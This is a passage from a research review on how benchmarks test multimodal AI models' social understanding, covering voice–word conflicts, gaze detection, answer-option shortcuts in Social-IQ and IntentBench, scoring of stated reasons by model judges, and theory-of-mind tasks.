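These effects are modest. With one of the prompts, GPT-audio got 42% of the MELD lines wrong when it had both text and sound. An odds ratio of 1.15 would raise that to about 45%.

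Jing and Laban suggest that the models have trouble combining two channels that disagree. The last column makes this less certain, because on CMU-MOSEI the score predicted errors just as well when the model received only words and had no voice to reconcile them with. The score may partly identify unusual or ambiguous wording. The best support for their explanation comes from the acted sentences, where more conflict went with fewer errors until the model received the sound.

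The results also varied between models and methods. Only GPT-audio showed a significant effect with sound in all three collections. On MELD, the other two models' estimates were in the same direction but not significant. On CMU-MOSEI, neither showed a clear effect, though Jing and Laban tested them on smaller samples there. The MELD effect did not hold when they used a different voice-analysis program, and the CMU-MOSEI effect was no longer significant when they counted unusable answers as errors.

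People also disagree about which utterances contain a conflict. Two raters per collection judged samples of 120 to 180 utterances, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.42 to 0.46. Each rater agreed more with the automatic score than with the other rater, so the score probably captures something people perceive. But two raters are very few, and the score is better for estimating average difficulty than for judging whether a particular speaker was being sarcastic.

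In 23.9% of the high-conflict lines from MELD, which contains everyday dialogue, the voice pointed to the labelled emotion and the words were misleading, compared with about 3% in the acted sentences. A line such as "Oh, that's so Monica" could be warm or sarcastic depending on the delivery. Yet GPT-audio's accuracy on MELD fell when sound was added, from 59.7% to 58.0% with one prompt and from 60.6% to 54.0% with the other.

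### Where people look and point

Transcripts leave out gaze, and captions often do too. Vision-language models, which take images and text, could in principle detect gaze from the image. *VL4Gaze* (December 2025) still described it as unclear whether they could interpret gaze reliably.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested this under controlled conditions. They photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects, and asked models which one. In a first round with 900 photographs, 94 of 111 models did no better than chance, while 59 people answered 89% of their questions correctly. The main study used 1,360 new photographs, and a revised version of the paper includes GPT-5.2. These are the results for photographs in which the person turned their head naturally:

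| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (first-round photographs, about equally hard) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze program | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In other photographs, the person faced one object and moved only their eyes to look at another. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the person was looking at. All the models were more accurate when head and eyes pointed the same way. Low resolution does not explain the gap, since people coped with the same small images and larger ones did not help GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is training data, in which head and eyes usually point the same way and the eyes are rarely clear.

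Gaze-LLE, the program that supplies gaze directions to Platt and colleagues' classroom system, had the same bias. When head and eyes pointed to different objects, one version was right 15.65% of the time, worse than guessing. Further training on these photographs raised this to 34.15%. If a student faces the board while looking at a neighbour's phone, the input to the language model could therefore wrongly describe the student as looking at the board. Gaze-LLE had matched human performance on an older benchmark of internet photographs, where head direction is often enough to get the answer.

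The main study used photographs of only one man, and nobody knows how often people's heads and eyes point in different directions in everyday life. The models were also told to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, and newer models may do better, but to show this they would need to pass a test that separates head direction from eye direction.

Following several people is harder because a model must also track who is looking or pointing at whom. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, built a benchmark of about 1,000 questions on gaze, gestures such as pointing, and combinations of the two:

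| Model | Gaze | Gesture | Both together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8% | 67.6% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 60.4% | 39.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2% | 46.5% | 37.3% | 37.0% |

All three models did worse on gaze than on gesture, even though numbered boxes around the people in the videos made them much easier to tell apart. But models also produced most of the reference answers. A gaze program estimated where people were looking, Gemini labelled the gestures and wrote the questions, and human reviewers checked only a subset. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct answers that conflict with wrong labels. Gemini could also have benefited from its own labels, though it led GPT-5.4 by about seven points on gaze, which it didn't label, as well as on gesture.

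Kim and colleagues also trained models on similar questions, rewarding them for naming the right people in their reasoning. This raised a small Qwen model's overall score from 43.0% to 52.6%, ahead of Gemini. Much of the weakness therefore seems correctable. But the same training added less than two points on three other social benchmarks. Part of what the model learned may be how this dataset labels gaze, including any mistakes the gaze program makes.

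### When text is enough

Liu and colleagues defend the pipeline on the grounds that many of the tasks in their review do not require a full understanding of the original video and sound. Text also takes less computation to process, and a person can read exactly what the language model received, which is much harder with an omni-model.

The defence holds when the text preserves every cue that could change the answer, or when the exceptions are rare and harmless. Sarcasm from Ben in his meeting with Ana would not change a list of tasks from the meeting, but it would change a report on how he treats his colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a system that analysed videos from transcripts and still frames. The system identified concrete content well but was less accurate on emotion and communication style.

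Models given captions sometimes match models given the full video on benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that text is enough, because the questions may not have required the video. A better test is to give one group of people the same text as the model and another group the recording. If both groups reach the same answers, the text is probably enough for that task. If they don't, even a perfect language model would have to guess what the text leaves out.

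Researchers should report separate results for cases where a person's voice or face contradicts their words, because an average can hide errors on these cases. If they make up 5% of a test, a system could get all of them wrong and still score 95% overall.

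## Correct answers that do not rest on the behaviour shown

Many tests of social understanding in video are multiple-choice, and their wording can give away the answer. Suppose a clip shows a meeting, and the question is how a man reacts when a colleague interrupts him. The options are "He is annoyed but lets her finish", "He starts dancing", "He is asleep" and "No". Almost anyone would pick the first option without watching the clip, because dancing and sleeping are unlikely in a meeting and "No" doesn't answer the question.

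Other clues are harder for people to notice. If the question writers took more care over the right answers than the wrong ones, the right answers may be longer or more specific. A model trained on thousands of questions by the same writers can learn this pattern and use it to answer new questions.

Researchers check for clues in the questions and answer options with a question-only control, in which the model receives both but none of the behaviour. A score well above chance shows that the model can answer some of the questions without seeing the behaviour.

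### Social-IQ and its answer options

Social-IQ, released in 2019, has 1,015 videos of social interactions, with about six questions per video. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers. In the four-option version, a model has to pick the one correct answer.

Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained T5-small, a small language model, on only the answer options from Social-IQ, without the videos or questions. It chose the correct answer 100% of the time. On Social-IQ 2.0, a 2023 successor with almost entirely new questions, it scored 63.35%, where chance is 25%.

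To find out how T5-small chose the correct answers, the researchers swapped some of the options. First they replaced each correct answer with the correct answer to a different question. T5-small still picked it every time, although it no longer answered the question. Then they restored the correct answers and replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. The score dropped to 25.03%. T5-small had learned what correct answers in this collection look like, but not how to match them to questions.

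The second swap became the basis of a repaired benchmark, DeSIQ, in which every option is a correct answer to some question. From the options alone, T5-small now scored between 29% and 36%. But a version that processed the question and options together still reached about 62% without the video. The repair had left another clue, because an answer to a different question often doesn't fit the one being asked, as when "in the kitchen" is an option for why someone is laughing.

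### The audit of IntentBench

IntentBench, from 2025, tests whether models can judge intentions, emotions and deception. Of its 2,689 questions, 2,356 come from Social-IQ 2.0. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (De Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026), published in August, audits it.

The team removed 192 of the Social-IQ questions as broken. In some, the answer marked correct was nonsense, such as "this is a test" or "N/A (Wrong video clip)". In others, two options were nearly identical, or the list contained both "Yes" and "Yes" followed by a reason. The team ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked and read from the most suspicious down until 300 in a row were sound. Fewer than half went unread, and a few of those may also be broken.

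Four small language models received the questions and answer options without the videos. All four chose the correct answer on 616 questions, or 26% of the Social-IQ part. Independent guessing among four options would have produced about nine such questions. Because this count includes only questions that all four models answered correctly, a single model can answer many more than 616 from the text.

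IntentBench's developers had tried to prevent this. They used GPT-4o, without the video, to look for options that were too easy to rule out. In 1,264 questions, they replaced at least one wrong option with the correct answer to another question about the same video. They chose the right questions to change, since these included 536 of the 616 that all four language models answered correctly. But the new options did not make the questions harder for the models. All four were correct on 42.4% of the changed questions, compared with 39.2% when the same questions had their original options. The replacements also caused 57 of the 192 broken questions, in some cases because the new option was also correct. The developers then measured the improvement with GPT-4o, which they had also used to make the changes, so they probably overestimated it.

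The swaps had a different effect on models that received the video and sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small omni-model from Alibaba, scored 84.7% on the 1,264 questions with their original options and 74.8% with the new ones. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the new options mislead models because they are true of the video, even though they answer a different question. Being true of the video would not make the options more misleading to a model that ignored it. The comparison with the language models is loose because their figures count only unanimous correct answers, but it is some evidence that omni-models use the video and sound.

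The audit produced a "clean" version of the benchmark, without the broken questions, and a "hard" version that also leaves out the 616:

| Model and input | Original (2,689 questions) | Clean (2,497) | Hard (1,899) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanOmniV2, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, video and sound | 64.6% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, text only | 55.1% | 57.9% | 46.9% |
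| Granite 4.1, text only | 52.1% | 53.7% | 41.5% |

Chance on the hard version is about 28%. Qwen2.5-Omni's score without the video therefore covers this share of its margin above chance:

(46.9 − 28) / (63.2 − 28) = 18.9 / 35.2 ≈ 54%

That makes 63.2% much weaker evidence that the model can interpret behaviour, because the same model can get more than half of the margin when it is shown no behaviour.

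Answering correctly without the video doesn't prove that the model ignores the video when it has one. Someone might guess from a question that a child is crying over a dropped ice cream, and then watch the child drop it. The guess would have been enough, but the person still used what they saw. The averages also don't show whether the model gets the same questions right in both conditions. Out of every 100 questions, it answers about 63 correctly with the video and 47 without it, so the number it gets right both times could be anywhere from 10 to 47.

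A more direct test would use the same question and answer options with two filmed versions of a scene, each with a different correct answer. A model that chose the same option both times would not be using the difference between the videos.

### Captions, and training without reasoning

A caption written without knowledge of the question was almost as useful as the recording. De Vries and colleagues had a captioning model describe each video in detail, then tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the hard version with three kinds of input. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of input, using questions from the same sources, and repeated the test.

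| Input | All questions, before training | All questions, after training | Emotion questions, before training | Emotion questions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 46.9% | 62.0% | 37.7% | 75.8% |
| With a caption | 62.1% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| With video and sound | 63.2% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 86.8% |

A good caption may contain everything needed to answer these questions, in which case the modality-to-text pipeline is adequate for them. Or Qwen2.5-Omni may fail to pick up the finer details of the recording. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the captioning model is built on Qwen2.5-Omni and probably misses similar details.

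The first row is more worrying because training improved the question-only score by 15 points, more than twice the gain with either of the other inputs. On the emotion questions, the trained model scored 75.8% without any video, higher than the untrained model's score with video and sound. It had no face or voice to interpret, so it must have learned which answers tend to be correct in this collection. A developer who reported only the 86.8% could easily present it as skill at recognising emotion.

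On roughly 200 questions about whether a speaker is lying, all six combinations of input and training scored between 60.0% and 63.5%. A model can score 60% without the recording, so a similar score with it is no evidence that the model can detect lies.

HumanOmniV2, the model at the top of the audit table, is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that its developers trained to summarise the context and reason step by step before answering. De Vries and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions to give only the letter of the answer. Their version scored 70.4% on the hard questions, compared with 66.9% for HumanOmniV2, and took 1.2 seconds per question instead of 8.3.

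Some of that lead may come from learned answer habits. But the plain version also did better on two benchmarks from other sources, scoring 65.2% against 58.5% on Daily-Omni and 48.8% against 47.1% on WorldSense. All of these experiments used one small base model, so they are weak evidence about reasoning in larger models, but they show that a model can answer social questions correctly without writing out any reasons. When a model does write out reasons, they may therefore have played no part in producing its answer.

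### PsycheMME

Some newer benchmarks score a model's rationale, meaning the reasons it states for its answer. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in October, introduced one with 890 choice questions and 110 open ones about 630 video episodes from research collections, public vlogs and interviews. Software agents drafted the questions, and one agent had to answer each draft without access to the proposed answer. Five researchers with psychology backgrounds then reviewed the questions and kept only those they all approved.

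The questions cover eight abilities. The table compares the best of 17 models on each ability with the average of five people, who answered a random sample of 300 questions:

| Ability | What the model has to judge | Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Who is speaking, acting or being addressed | 186 | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Psychological understanding | What someone feels or thinks, and why | 320 | 82.3% | 82.8% |
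| Need | What support someone wants, and whether they would accept it | 97 | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| Timing | Whether to respond now, wait or stay out of it | 72 | 66.7% | 79.4% |
| Verbal response | What to say, and in what tone | 97 | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| Action | What to do physically, such as help or step back | 94 | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| Memory | How earlier events and preferences bear on the present | 61 | 98.4% | 82.5% |
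| Risk | Whether an action could cause harm or cross a boundary | 73 | 93.2% | 89.2% |

Choosing the best model separately for each ability slightly overstates the models' performance. Still, a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 85.7% across the eight abilities, about the same as people's 84.8%. People's largest lead was in timing. All these results are based on recordings, where the model's choice affects no one.

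To find out how much the answers depended on the recordings, Hu and colleagues took away parts of the input from two models:

| Input | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 64.04% | 57.22% |
| With a transcript | 67.04% | 60.05% |
| With video frames, no transcript | 73.44% | 65.67% |
| With a transcript and one still image | 72.28% | 66.16% |
| Everything | 76.54% | 69.65% |

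Qwen3.5-9B got 84% of its full-episode score on PsycheMME without any access to the episode. This figure isn't comparable with the 54% for IntentBench, because PsycheMME mixes several question formats and its chance level is hard to work out. Given a transcript and a single frame from the middle of the video, the model came within about four points of its full-episode score. So most of these questions require very little information about what happens over time, even though they are about social behaviour.

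The average hides large differences between abilities. Without the video frames, Qwen3.5-9B lost 31 points on grounding, because a transcript seldom reveals who is looking at whom. The grounding score is therefore much better evidence that a model uses the video than the overall score is.

The most convincing control concerned memory. On 40 questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5% with no history of the person, 82.5% with the relevant history, and an average of 45.0% with a history from a different question. The gain came from the content of the relevant history, since adding unrelated text barely changed the score. The same design would work for video: if the score fell to the question-only level with an unrelated clip and recovered with the correct one, the correct clip must have supplied useful information.

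### Scoring the reasons

PsycheMME has a second score, called Verified, that reduces the credit for a correct answer if the reasons are poor. A language model acts as the judge and compares the stated reasons with descriptions of the relevant cues. The score for each question is

s = a · c · e · l / 1.44

Here a is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the model gave an informative reason and 0 if it didn't. The factor e is 1.2 if the cues strongly support the reasons, 1.0 if support is normal, 0.8 if it is weak and 0.5 if the reasons contradict the cues. The factor l rates the logic using the same four values. Both factors are 0 if there is nothing to assess. Dividing by 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2) makes the maximum 1.

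Take a correct answer with normal support and acceptable logic:

1 × 1 × 1.0 × 1.0 / 1.44 = 0.694

A correct answer with ordinary reasons earns 69.4% of the credit. One with weak support but fully coherent logic earns 0.8 × 1.2 / 1.44, or 66.7%. A correct answer can still earn 41.7% even when its reasons contradict the cues. A model could therefore get a Verified score of about 70% by answering everything correctly with ordinary reasons, or by answering 70% correctly with excellent ones, so the score doesn't show how often the judge accepted the reasons.

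The 17 models gave 569 correct answers to the timing questions, and the judge rated the support for 283 of them (49.74%) as weak or contradicted. The figure was 7.62% for correct answers to the other single-choice questions. In one example, Gemini picked the right way to respond but justified it with cues from the wrong part of the video.

Guessing probably explains some of this. The models answered fewer than half of the timing questions correctly, and a model that guesses correctly has no good reason for its answer. Timing may also be harder to justify in words, because the evidence can be a half-second pause or an unfinished gesture. Either way, a correct answer about when to speak is poor evidence that the model noticed what made the moment right.

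Training can widen the gap between answers and reasons. When Hu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on similar questions, its answer score rose from 47.7% to 72.6%, but its Verified score rose only from 37.7% to 52.1%. The training examples contained the answer and a single observation, so the model had little chance to learn to give fuller reasons. Its accuracy on timing fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

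### Comparing reasons, descriptions and labels

An alternative to having a judge grade reasons is to compare them with the reasons people give. For this purpose, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Social Genome*, collected 1,486 explanations of answers to Social-IQ 2.0 questions. The explanations contain 5,777 steps, and annotators marked whether each step relied on something visible, the words, the voice or outside knowledge. A program then turns every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

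similarity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, hⱼ)

The formula takes the similarity between each of the model's n steps eᵢ and the human step hⱼ closest to it in meaning, then averages these similarities. A value of 1 means that every model step has the same meaning as some human step.

No model reached 0.5 on this measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores matter less now than the measure's weakness. Video-ChatGPT often had the highest similarity scores, yet its answers were among the least accurate. Evidently a model can mention the same kinds of things as people do and still draw the wrong conclusion. A good explanation can also score badly, because each question has only one human explanation and people can reach the same answer from different cues.

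About half of the steps (51%) in the human explanations used outside knowledge, such as what a raised arm usually means. People need general knowledge to understand a situation, so a model that uses it to answer from the question alone is showing part of what social competence requires. But general knowledge is not enough when the person shown doesn't behave as people usually do.

A test is harder to pass from wording alone when it has no answer options. In *Social Caption*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions from Social-IQ 2.0 and also describe one-minute videos in their own words. People rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 on each of six aspects, including the emotional dynamics and how closely the model followed its instructions, so totals range from 6 to 30.

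Qwen2.5-Omni scored 68.4% on the multiple-choice questions, about the same as other models of its size, but its descriptions of what was relevant to a question averaged only 8.9 out of 30, compared with 23.5 for a sister model, Qwen2.5-VL. The test may have put Qwen2.5-Omni at a disadvantage, because it is designed for live audio and video and all the models received transcripts instead of sound. But a text-only model given the transcripts scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so a score of 68.4% is not strong evidence of understanding the videos.

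Benchmarks can also record where the evidence for each answer lies. In *CogniRoute* (June 2026), Shen, Tian and colleagues released OmniSocialBench, which labels each question by whether the answer depends on what is visible, what is audible, both together, or a conflict between them. It also marks the seconds of video that contain the evidence. With these labels, researchers could check whether a model fails mainly when voice and face disagree.

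The main results table, however, gives only answer accuracy for each type of social question. The team's own model scored 59.4%, and the next best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.1%. The team trained its model on 118,000 examples prepared in the same way as the test questions. Given de Vries and colleagues' result with question-only training, part of that lead could come from learned answer habits. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced the automatic labels, although people checked all the labels in the test set.

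### How far stated reasons and their judges can be trusted

A model can give reasons that fit the cues without having used those cues to reach its answer. For PsycheMME, Hu and colleagues asked for the answer first and the reasons after it, and they ran Qwen3.5-9B with its separate thinking step turned off. If the model followed this format, it produced its answer before any of its explanation.

In the question-only control, Qwen3.5-9B had no access to the episodes but still had a Verified score of 57.05%, or 89% of its answer score. With all inputs available, the proportion was 87%. So the judge accepted reasons about behaviour the model had never received about as readily as reasons based on the recording. The question and options often describe the situation, so a model can guess from them which cues were probably present. A Verified score therefore does not show whether the model used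 the video.

Stated reasons are still useful. A teacher who reads that a student "looked at the door three times" can check the recording, and a false reason is a warning not to rely on the conclusion. The timing results show that poor reasons can also reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone would miss. But to find out whether an answer depended on a cue, a tester has to change the cue. If a model cites a sharp tone as evidence that someone is annoyed, the tester can replace the voice with a neutral one and see whether the answer changes.

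Another worry is that the judge is often a language model too, with weaknesses similar to those of the models it scores. PsycheMME's judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 17 models tested. It received only written descriptions of the cues, so it could not detect a wrong description or credit a real cue that nobody had written down. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. On 21 of the 72 timing questions, at least five of the eight proprietary models picked the same wrong option, so a judge may well accept a common error.

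The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, showed no obvious bias towards its own answers. It kept 91% of its answer score after verification, compared with 93% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five psychology experts also reviewed 300 of its decisions and agreed with them 90% of the time. But they could see each decision and its justification before giving their view, which makes agreement more likely. Having them rate the reasons first, without seeing the judge's verdict, would be a stronger check.

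Other judges have scored descriptions much too high. In Social Caption, InternVL3-8B gave its own general descriptions of the videos an average of 29.6 out of 30, while people gave them 21.8. Most of this gap was general leniency, since it also gave Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions 29.3, compared with 23.2 from people. Mathur and colleagues also found mild self-preference in the judges, and recommend using their scores mainly to compare models. The judges did pass one basic test by giving low scores to descriptions paired with the wrong video.

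The agreement figures for these judges look better than they are. For most aspects of the descriptions, at least one judge agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. The measure was an F1 score, which sorts ratings into two classes and combines two proportions: how many of the judge's positive ratings are right, and how many of the people's positive ratings it finds. Suppose people rate 85% of descriptions as good. A judge that called every description good would be right 85% of the time and would find all the good ones, so its F1 score would be

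2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.92

A judge that gives every case the same answer can score as high as many of the published values, but its Cohen's kappa would be 0.

A test can check a model's evidence without a judge. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a general test of video and sound with 1,027 questions, requires models to give the times at which the evidence appears as well as the answer. A program compares these times with those marked by experts. Suppose a decisive remark lasts from second 10 to second 14, and the model points to seconds 12 to 18. The two intervals share two seconds and together cover eight, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The stricter of the benchmark's two main scores multiplies the credit for the answer by the smaller of the overlaps for sound and video.

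The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 79.4% of the questions correctly but scored only 35.1% on this measure. Human experts scored 96.8% and 94.3% respectively. Some of the gap may come from difficulty in stating exact times rather than from missing the evidence. For example, a model could detect a sigh and interpret it correctly but place it three seconds too late.

The team had also removed or rewritten questions that models could answer from text, sound or video alone. One model, MiMo-V2.5, scored 56.8% with video and sound, but 26.8% with video alone and 30.0% with sound alone. Careful screening can therefore produce questions that require both video and sound, and the same procedure could work for questions about social behaviour.

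## Inferring beliefs and intentions, and whether success shows understanding

People act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. Psychologists test whether children grasp this with the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. Children usually begin to pass at about age four. AI researchers now give language models similar tasks. Many models pass, but researchers disagree about whether this shows that the models understand people.

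### One scene, written and filmed

Maya puts her keys in a kitchen drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves the keys to a backpack. Maya comes back for her keys. Where will she look first?

Maya will look for the keys in the drawer, because she doesn't know that Tom moved them to the backpack. To get this false-belief item right, a test-taker has to distinguish where the keys are from where Maya thinks they are. If Maya had stayed and watched Tom, she would look in the backpack. Researchers call that version a true-belief item. Passing it is weak evidence by itself, since anyone who kept track of the keys would get it right. But a good test needs both versions, because a model could pass every false-belief item by always naming the first hiding place.

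Some tasks, called second-order, involve inferring what one person thinks another person thinks. Suppose Maya saw Tom through the window and he didn't notice. She will look in the backpack, but Tom expects her to open the drawer.

A silent video of the same scene demands much more perception:

| What the model needs to know | In the story | In the silent video |
|---|---|---|
| What moved, and where to | One sentence names the keys and the backpack | Tom's hand hides the keys, so the model has to infer what he is carrying |
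| Whether Maya was there | "Goes out" | She leaves the picture, perhaps only for the other side of the room |
| Whether she could see the move | Follows from her absence | Depends on the door, where she stood, which way she was looking and what was in the way |
| What she wants when she returns | "For her keys" | She pats her pockets and looks around |

The camera may also have a clear view of the drawer while an open fridge door blocks Maya's. The model then has to infer what Maya can see, because the video doesn't show her view. If it wrongly answers "backpack", the answer doesn't show whether it missed that Maya couldn't see the drawer or registered this but failed to draw the right conclusion. The first error is likely whenever the person stays in the room, because vision models often mistake head direction for gaze direction.

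### Tests with pictures and video

MMToM-QA, from 2024, has 600 questions that combine video and text about a person in a household. MuMA-ToM, from 2025, is also set in homes but involves several people. Both mainly test beliefs and intentions. MOMENTS, also from 2025, uses short films and covers seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perceptions and non-literal communication such as sarcasm. All three are multiple-choice, so they need question-only controls.

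Footage of real or realistic rooms can also leave unclear what a character has seen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, point out that the video in MMToM-QA doesn't show whether the main character saw a plate. If a person can't tell, a model's wrong answer is not evidence that it reasons poorly about beliefs.

The questions in *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) have no answer options. The team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate new stories and pictures in the style of an illustrated booklet that psychologists use with children. Three people checked the results and had to redo about two thirds of the pictures. The benchmark has 591 stories with 1,976 questions, and it covers moral reasoning as well as the seven mental states.

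In one story, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts that he would prefer a blue robot. She doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. To explain his surprise, a model has to infer that Leo thought his mother had heard him, and so took her apology to mean that the robots were sold out.

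A story counts as correct only if the model gets every question about it right:

| | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is sufficient, no pictures shown | 76.1% | 93.2% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Text is sufficient, pictures shown | 81.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| Pictures are necessary | 52.0% | 62.5% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| – perceptions | 68.8% | 60.9% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
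| – intentions | 40.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 29.3% |
| – moral reasoning | 25.0% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| – non-literal communication | 56.3% | 90.7% | 69.8% | 76.7% |

The strict scoring partly explains why people did so badly. With an average of 3.34 questions per story, someone who got 94% of individual questions right would get every question right in only about 81% of the stories. Chen and colleagues also found that adults overthought the stories or overlooked details.

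When the pictures were necessary, people did better than the models on perceptions and intentions, the categories closest to working out what Maya saw. However, the human percentages fit only 50 attempted stories, in which case the lead on intentions would be 4 stories out of 10. The overall human score would then have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the best model's overall lead over people is uncertain too.

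One picture story shows how hard it can be to explain an error. Marie's father can see a small cookie and a medium one, but not the large one on a shelf. Marie asks for "the big cookie", so he packs the medium one, the biggest he can see. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the large cookie. When told he packed the medium one, they suggested that the large one might be too much for a snack. They may have missed that he couldn't see the shelf, or noticed it but failed to use it. Adding one sentence about what the father could see would show which explanation is right.

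Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack a consistent theory of mind, partly because the models often failed to explain surprises like Leo's. But people completed only 25% of the stories in that category, while the best models completed 57%, so if those failures count against the models, they should count against the people as well.

### Separating perception from inference

Li and colleagues built GridToM to control exactly what each character could see. Its 1,296 short videos show two characters moving around three rooms on a grid. A character can see what happens in the next room only when the door is open. Each false-belief video has a matching true-belief video, and the model chooses between two answers. In the main condition, it also receives a written description.

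| | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o got every false-belief item right, but it nearly always answered as if the character had missed the move, even when the door was open. A test with only false-belief items would have hidden this mistake. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o made the same mistake with text alone. The text was clear enough, since Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, got everything right from it. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned the usual pattern of false-belief tasks and applied it where it didn't fit.

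In about 89% of pairs, GPT-4o with video alone got exactly one of the two versions right, as it would if it gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed.

Li and colleagues also examined attention heads in two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. These components determine which parts of the input a model combines at each step. Using probes, they found that many heads carried information about whether a statement matched the character's belief. They then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with correct beliefs. With video and text, LLaVA's score for getting both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, and Qwen2-VL's from 23.6% to 31.2%.

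Some of the failure arises after perception, since the models contained relevant information that their answers didn't reflect. Even the improved scores are poor, because tossing a coin for each question would get both versions right 25% of the time. Since the answer depends on a door in every story, the experiment can't show whether the models represent beliefs or follow a rule about doors.

*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) separates observation from inference in a task using real footage. One person wears a camera, and the model must predict where a second person thinks the wearer is, such as behind them to the left. When Gemini did this in one step, it was right 34.4% of the time. In the two-step version, Gemini 2.5 Pro first recorded observations, such as which way the second person was facing, and a text model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drew the conclusion from them. Accuracy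 rose to 49.8%, or 50.7% with more detailed observations. When neither person could see the other, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 47.7%.

Separating the steps may have helped, but the two-step version also used a different model for the conclusion, which could explain part of the gain. The paper's abstract gives a baseline of 42%, which would make the gain about half as large. The observations were also often wrong. From video, Gemini identified the second person's orientation correctly only 59.7% of the time. Mistakes in perception therefore probably caused many of the remaining errors. Running the second step on observations that people had corrected would show how many of them.

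This test also probably doesn't measure beliefs. The reference answers come from a dataset about where people and objects really are, and nobody seems to have asked the second person where they thought the wearer was. A model could apparently do well by working out the wearer's true position from the other person's point of view. That is a useful skill, but it doesn't require understanding that someone can be mistaken.

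### Altered items, then and now

Early results on written tasks were contradictory. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that language models did poorly on questions about social common sense. Kosinski then tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

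Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to Kosinski's tasks. In one original task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had passed the original still predicted that Sam would believe the label. Shapira and colleagues found similar failures across a wider set of tasks that year, and attributed the earlier successes to shallow shortcuts. *FANToM* (2023) summarised the evidence as showing that models had not yet reached human level, though worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped.

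The altered tasks also have weaknesses. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that people also do worse on them, though not as badly as the models did. A model might fail because it didn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, which would be a gap in its knowledge of materials rather than in its reasoning about beliefs. Extra sentences can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why and conclude that she has to rely on the label.

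Newer models perform much better on altered items. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new items based on Ullman's principles, because models may have trained on the originals. They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. These models were consistently more robust to altered items and rewordings than models without such reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models are better at finding answers they could already produce, and haven't acquired a new kind of theory of mind. That fits earlier research on reasoning in other subjects, but a behavioural test can't really confirm it.

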